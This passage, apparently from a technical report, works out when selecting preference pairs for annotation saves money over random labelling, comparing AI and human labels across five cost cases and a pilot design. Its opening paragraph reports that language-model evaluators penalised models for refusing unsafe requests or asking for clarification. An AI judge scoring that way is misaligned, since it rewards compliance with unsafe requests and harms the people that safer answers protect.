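AI judges agree with one another more than people do. In *TaP*, language models agreed on over 90% of pairs, compared with nearly 80% for people. This makes their labels less noisy, but if a judge always picks a winner, its labels don't show that a third of users might want the other answer. Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as evaluators consistently pick a winner on disputed pairs. These evaluators penalised models for refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification, even where people were divided.

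Human labels, as developers normally use them, also lose information about disagreement. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on human verdicts were just as decisive on disputed pairs. To keep the disagreement, they had to train on every annotator's verdict separately and have the model predict a distribution of rewards instead of one number. That requires several human labels per pair, which makes it the most expensive option.

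A more serious concern is that AI errors can be systematic. More labels average out random errors but reinforce systematic ones. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than people did, and the other judge and the alternative prompts produced similar gaps. Classifiers trained on AI labels were also more confident when they were wrong. With GPT-5.2 labels, 11% to 30% of errors came with a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% with human labels. A moderation team that reviews only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more errors.

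However, the border-control comments had a negligible effect on overall accuracy, and the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had the same balance of false alarms and missed cases as those trained on human labels. Human labels are also not always better for training. Lee and colleagues, who developed the Alignment Data Map, found that their automatic scores agreed with human annotators on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. On the pairs where the two disagreed, training on the automatic verdicts gave better results. If a language model also graded those results, as is usual on benchmarks of this kind, the automatic verdicts may have done better only because they matched the grader's preferences.

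## The break-even calculation for five cases

Selection saves money when g is above 1 + (r·s + F/n)/c, where r·s is the computing cost per label, F/n is each label's share of the set-up cost and c is the label price. None of the studies of selection methods reports this threshold, so the thresholds and dollar amounts below are new calculations from published prices and settings and estimated operation counts. The five cases start with F at zero to isolate the computing cost.

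### Assumptions about computing

| Assumption | Value used | Tenfold worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPU price | $3.53 per H100-hour | $35.30 |
| Efficiency of gradients and projection | 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second | 4% |
| Generation cost, 500 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter model | 0.07 H100-seconds | 0.7 H100-seconds |

Real GPU prices already vary almost this much. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s at $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July, and the October update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists $1.49 to $6.98. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median posted price of $1.60 in November 2026 for a group of chips that includes the H100, H200 and A100. A careful buyer could therefore pay less than $3.53.

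The assumed efficiency of 40% may be too high. At that rate, one gradient with its projection takes 0.039 H100-seconds and costs $0.000038. Raghavendra and colleagues timed a fine-tuning run that cost $0.000175 per example on a cheaper GPU, more than four times as much, although its training answers averaged only 457 characters. They trained for two epochs, so each pass cost half that if the hour they reported covers both. A tenfold allowance is therefore reasonable.

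### Cases 1 and 2: human labels and a small model

Case 1 uses the ActiveDPO settings of Lin and colleagues, with a seven-billion-parameter model, 500-token responses and 60 candidate pairs per label. Those 60 pairs take 60 responses. The calculation for one label is:

- generation: 60 × 0.070 s = 4.2 s
- gradients and projection: 60 × 0.039 s = 2.35 s
- cost: 6.55 s × $3.53 / 3,600 = $0.0064
- minimum g at the middle label price: 1 + 0.0064/2.05 = 1.003

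The label costs about 320 times as much as the computing. Even at ten cents a label, the lowest published price, g only has to exceed 1.06. If all three assumptions are ten times too favourable, computing costs $0.64 per label and the threshold for a $2.05 label rises to 1.31. So Lin and colleagues' claim that annotation costs far more than selection holds for human labels.

Case 2 keeps the same computing cost but uses Zhu and Kang's figure of $100 per expert label. The minimum g is 1 + 0.0064/100, or 1.00006. For 1,000 labels, the developer would pay $100,000 for expert labelling and $6.42 for computing, and a g of 1.01 would save $1,000. The $100 figure may be too high for a comparison, but at $10 per label the minimum g is still only 1.0006.

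### Case 3: AI labels

Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per preference label when they had GPT-4o annotate school mathematics in February 2025. Scoring 60 candidates with the same model and method costs $0.0064, nearly six times as much as the label it helps to choose, so the minimum g is 1 + 0.0064/0.0011, or 6.8.

The simple condition is a little too strict here because it leaves out the computing cost of random selection. Generating two responses costs about $0.00014, and training on the pair for four epochs about $0.00027. Together, these costs are negligible beside the price of a human label, but they are more than a third of the price of this AI label. Counting training on both sides and adding generation to random selection lowers the threshold to 5.2, which is still well above the values of 1 to 3 that most experiments suggest.

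More elaborate AI labels change the result. In its advice on budgeting, *Skywork-Reward-V2* assumes five cents for a label from a language model that sees similar human-labelled pairs, and one cent for a mostly automatic consistency check. The thresholds at those prices are 1.13 and 1.64. (Its worked example spends $25,000 on human labels and $25,000 on 500,000 five-cent labels. That uses up the $50,000 budget, so the several million one-cent pairs that it also includes would cost extra.)

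A developer could also score fewer candidates. Scoring 6 per label instead of 60 lowers the threshold at $0.0011 from 6.8 to 1.6. But picking the best of 6 candidates probably gives a lower g than picking the best of 60, and Lin and colleagues did not test how much lower.

### Case 4: long transcripts and a very large model

Now suppose the model uses 500 billion parameters for each token and each response is a 20,000-token transcript, such as the record of an AI agent's work on a task. The model is 71 times as large and the responses are 40 times as long, so each response takes about 2,860 times as much computing. Generating a response takes 200 H100-seconds, and computing its gradient takes 100. With 60 responses per label, generation costs $11.77 and scoring costs $5.90, for a total of $17.67.

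At $2.05 a label, g would have to exceed 9.6. Even if the transcripts already exist and the developer pays only for scoring, g must exceed 3.9. The estimate is also somewhat low, because it leaves out the extra work of attention over long texts. The model's weights alone would fill more than a dozen H100s, and dividing the work among them wastes some time.

However, $2.05 is too little to pay someone to judge two such transcripts properly. Together they contain about 30,000 words, which take about two hours to read at 240 words a minute. At the crowdworkers' wage of about $12 an hour, the reading alone costs $25 before fees. At the price per word that Lee and colleagues used for summaries, the label costs $66, and the minimum g is 1.27. The computing becomes hard to justify only if annotators see a short extract or the final result while the scoring program processes the full transcripts.

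The next table gives the computing per label for other sizes and lengths, at 60 responses per label.

| Parameters | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | $0.006 | $0.025 | $0.25 |
| 70 billion | $0.06 | $0.25 | $2.47 |
| 500 billion | $0.46 | $1.78 | $17.67 |

Longer responses raise both the scoring cost and the label price, but a larger model raises only the scoring cost. Model size is therefore more likely than response length to make selection cost more than it saves.

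The developer can reduce the computing cost in several ways. Taking all the pairs from sixteen responses to one prompt cuts the computing cost per label in Case 4 to $4.71. A score that needs only a forward pass halves the $5.90 for gradients, and a seven-billion-parameter scorer would reduce it to about eight cents. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a pipeline for choosing which responses to annotate, reports competitive results using responses from a smaller but more diverse set of models, so savings on generation may also be possible.

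### Case 5: measured times in online DPO

By Oh and colleagues' measurements, selection lengthened each cycle on an H200 by 172 seconds, to 181. At $4.56 an hour, the extra time costs 22 cents. (Tunguz, writing in April 2026, gives figures that imply a price of about $3.15 for an H200-hour, which would make it 15 cents.)

The computing cost per label depends on how many labels a cycle contains. The heading in the paper's table gives time in seconds per query, which could mean per label, but the text describes training on a newly queried batch, and each batch in the experiment had 64 pairs.

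- If a cycle covers 64 labels, selection adds 0.34 cents per label, and the minimum g at $2.05 is 1.002.
- If it covers one label, selection adds 22 cents, and the minimum g is 1.11.

The first reading is much more plausible. At 181 seconds per label, a run with 10,000 labels would take three weeks, and the 81 runs with active selection would take more than four and a half years of GPU time.

On that reading, the computing for a whole run costs $34, compared with $20,500 for human labels. If g is 1, the developer loses only the $34, but if g is 0.8, the developer also wastes $4,100 on labels. With human annotators, the main financial risk of a bad selection rule is wasted spending on labels rather than computing.

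### The minimum g in each case

The table gives the minimum g under the basic assumptions, then with each of them ten times worse. Case 5 uses a measured time, so only the GPU price varies.

| Case | Label price | Computing per label | Minimum g | GPU price × 10 | Efficiency ÷ 10 | Generation × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crowd labels, 7 billion parameters | $2.05 | $0.0064 | 1.003 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
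| 2. Expert labels, same model | $100 | $0.0064 | 1.00006 | 1.0006 | 1.0003 | 1.0004 |
| 3. AI labels, same model | $0.0011 | $0.0064 | 6.8 | 59 | 26 | 41 |
| 4. Long transcripts, crowd price | $2.05 | $17.67 | 9.6 | 87 | 36 | 61 |
| 4. Long transcripts, read in full | $66 | $17.67 | 1.27 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 5. Online DPO, cycle of 64 labels | $2.05 | $0.0034 | 1.002 | 1.02 | – | – |
| 5. Online DPO, cycle of one label | $2.05 | $0.22 | 1.11 | 2.1 | – | – |

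The conclusion for Cases 1 and 2 holds under every change. The conclusions for Case 3 and for Case 4 at the crowd price would reverse only if computing were much cheaper. At a tenth of the assumed GPU price, the threshold falls to 1.6 for Case 3 and 1.9 for Case 4, which a good selection method might reach.

### Engineering time and waiting annotators

For human labels and small models, the engineer who builds the scoring code costs far more than the GPUs that run it. Suppose building and testing the code takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, so F is $8,000. Over 10,000 labels, that adds $0.80 per label and raises the threshold in Case 1 from 1.003 to 1.39. A developer who can adapt existing code, such as that released by Oh and colleagues, may need much less time.

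The number of selected labels that a developer must buy to recover F is F / ((g − 1)·c − r·s).

| Case | g = 1.2 | g = 1.5 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crowd labels | 19,800 | 7,900 | 3,900 |
| 2. Expert labels | 400 | 160 | 80 |
| 3. AI labels | Never | Never | Never |
| 4. Long transcripts at $66 | Never | 520 | 170 |

Paying annotators to wait can also cost more than the computing. On a single H100, scoring and training between two ActiveDPO rounds take 5.7 minutes. If ten annotators are paid $12 an hour while they wait, the waiting costs $11.40 per round, or 23 cents for each of the 50 labels, and raises the threshold in Case 1 to 1.11. Eight H100s would do the same work in 43 seconds for about the same GPU bill, and would cut the cost of waiting to less than three cents per label.

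The developer can avoid most of the waiting by scoring the next batch while people label the current one. ActiveDPO allows this because its rule does not use the verdicts, but the scores then come from a model that is one round out of date.

Selection can also save calendar time. At 2,500 labels a week, the middle of the range for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 10,000 random labels take four weeks, while a method with a g of 2 takes two. That method would have to run about 50 rounds a week of 50 labels each, or one round every 48 minutes of a 40-hour week, which leaves enough time for 5.7 minutes of computing. This schedule would not work with a vendor that returns labels once a week.

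The 20% surcharge guessed earlier for hard pairs would raise the threshold by more than sixty times as much as the computing cost does in Case 1.

### Frequent retraining

ActiveDPO continues training from the previous round's model on only the 50 new pairs, which costs little. Retraining from scratch each round costs much more, because every round uses all the labels so far. Over 200 rounds and 10,000 labels, this takes about 100 times as much training as a single run on the full set. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the training cost rises from about $3 to $276, or 2.8 cents per label. In Case 4, retraining from scratch would cost $79 per label, several times the cost of selection.

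Asghari and colleagues describe retraining from scratch at short intervals as "computationally onerous". Their periodic algorithm restarts every 25,600 labels, so over 200,000 labels it does four to five times as much training as the final run alone. Restarting after every batch of 64 labels would take more than 1,500 times as much training as the final run. Their online algorithms avoid this repeated training by never restarting.

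ActiveDPO recomputes old gradients, which adds a similar cost. Averaged over 10,000 labels, this raises the computing cost in Case 1 from 0.64 to 1.4 cents per label, and the threshold to 1.007. In Case 4, it raises the computing cost to $37 per label, and the threshold for a $66 label from 1.27 to 1.56. Storing the old gradients would remove the extra cost, but they would come from an earlier version of the model.

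### Using the labels for a later model

Developers often reuse preference data when they replace a model. An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some reason to expect that labels selected for the old model will suit the new one less well.

The preference data that worked best for one fine-tuned copy of Gemma-2B led to the lowest win rate for another copy that had been fine-tuned differently. Lin and colleagues suggest that each model needed preference data that covered what its fine-tuning had left out.

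This evidence about reuse is indirect, because no selection method chose the preference data and there was no random sample for comparison. Successive versions of a commercial model probably also share much more of their training than these two did. By contrast, Xia and colleagues found that instruction data selected with a seven-billion-parameter model worked well for one with 13 billion, which supports reuse. A fair test would select labels for one model, train its successor on them, and compare the result with training on the same number of randomly chosen labels.

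Even a moderate loss of value matters financially. Suppose that a developer buys 10,000 selected labels at a g of 1.5, which do the work of 15,000 random ones. If they are worth only 10,000 random labels to the next model, the developer needs another 3,333 selected labels to make up the difference. The total for the two models is 13,333, compared with 15,000 random labels that serve both, so the saving falls from 33% to 11%. If the old labels are worth only 7,500 random ones, the developer needs 5,000 more and the saving disappears. (This assumes that random labels keep their full value, which is generous, because they too compare responses from an old model.)

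### Estimating g with a pilot

A developer does not know g before trying a method, and the published values come from other models, tasks and annotators. The developer can estimate g with a pilot that splits a small label budget between random and selected pairs.

1. Start with a model that has already had fine-tuning on example answers.
2. Buy 1,500 random labels and 1,500 selected ones, in three runs of 500 for each method. Every run has its own random seed, and every run with selection chooses its own pairs.
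3. Update the models on the same schedule in all six runs, so that any difference comes from the choice of pairs.
4. Test each model after every 100 labels. An AI judge can do this for a few dollars, and people then check the six final models on 250 prompts each.
5. Plot the average win rates against the number of labels on a logarithmic axis. The horizontal distance between the two curves gives g.

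The main difficulty is noise. If the win rate rises by b points with each doubling of the labels, and selection leads by Δ points, g is 2^(Δ/b). At four points per doubling, a g of 1.5 produces a lead of 2.3 points. When Oh and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2 to judge harmlessness, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.0 to 3.2 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three runs per method, two standard errors either side of the 2.3-point lead give a g between about 0.85 and 2.6, so the pilot could not show that selection helps. Ten runs per method would narrow the range to between 1.1 and 2.0.

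Ten runs of 500 human labels for each method would cost $20,500. With AI labels at $0.0011 each, they would cost $11, so it makes sense to run many seeds with AI labels first, then use human labels to check whether the saving remains when real annotators disagree. *ActiveUltraFeedback* took a related approach, generating and judging every response in advance so that many simulated selection runs could use the same data.

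Collapsed runs, like those that Oh and colleagues probably had with Gemma-2B, can make a pilot useless. A developer should watch answer length and general benchmark scores, and fix any collapse before measuring g.

A pilot can also be too short. Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 training examples, spending the whole budget on example answers worked better than spending part of it on preference labels. If the curves have hardly begun to rise after 500 labels, the distance between them can't be measured yet, and the runs need to be longer. The same study suggests first trying a different mixture of the two kinds of data, which is cheaper and needs no scoring. On three of its four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them example answers, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them example answers.

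The decision should account for the cost of the pilot itself. The developer can keep the pilot's 3,000 training labels for the final model, but the 1,500 human judgements of the final models cost $3,075, and the developer has to write the scoring code before learning whether it is useful. The next table gives the net saving from running a pilot and then using the better method, compared with buying only random labels. It assumes that the pilot correctly identifies the better method, that labels from separate runs can be combined, that each label costs $2.05, and that engineering costs $8,000.

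| True g | 20,000 random labels needed | 100,000 random labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$11,100 | −$11,100 |
| 1.5 | $1,500 | $55,800 |
| 2 | $7,800 | $89,600 |

If the three values of g are equally likely, the pilot loses about $600 on average for the smaller purchase and saves about $45,000 for the larger one. A developer who needs only 20,000 crowd labels would do better to buy them at random, unless the scoring code already exists or the developer has good reason to expect a g near 2.
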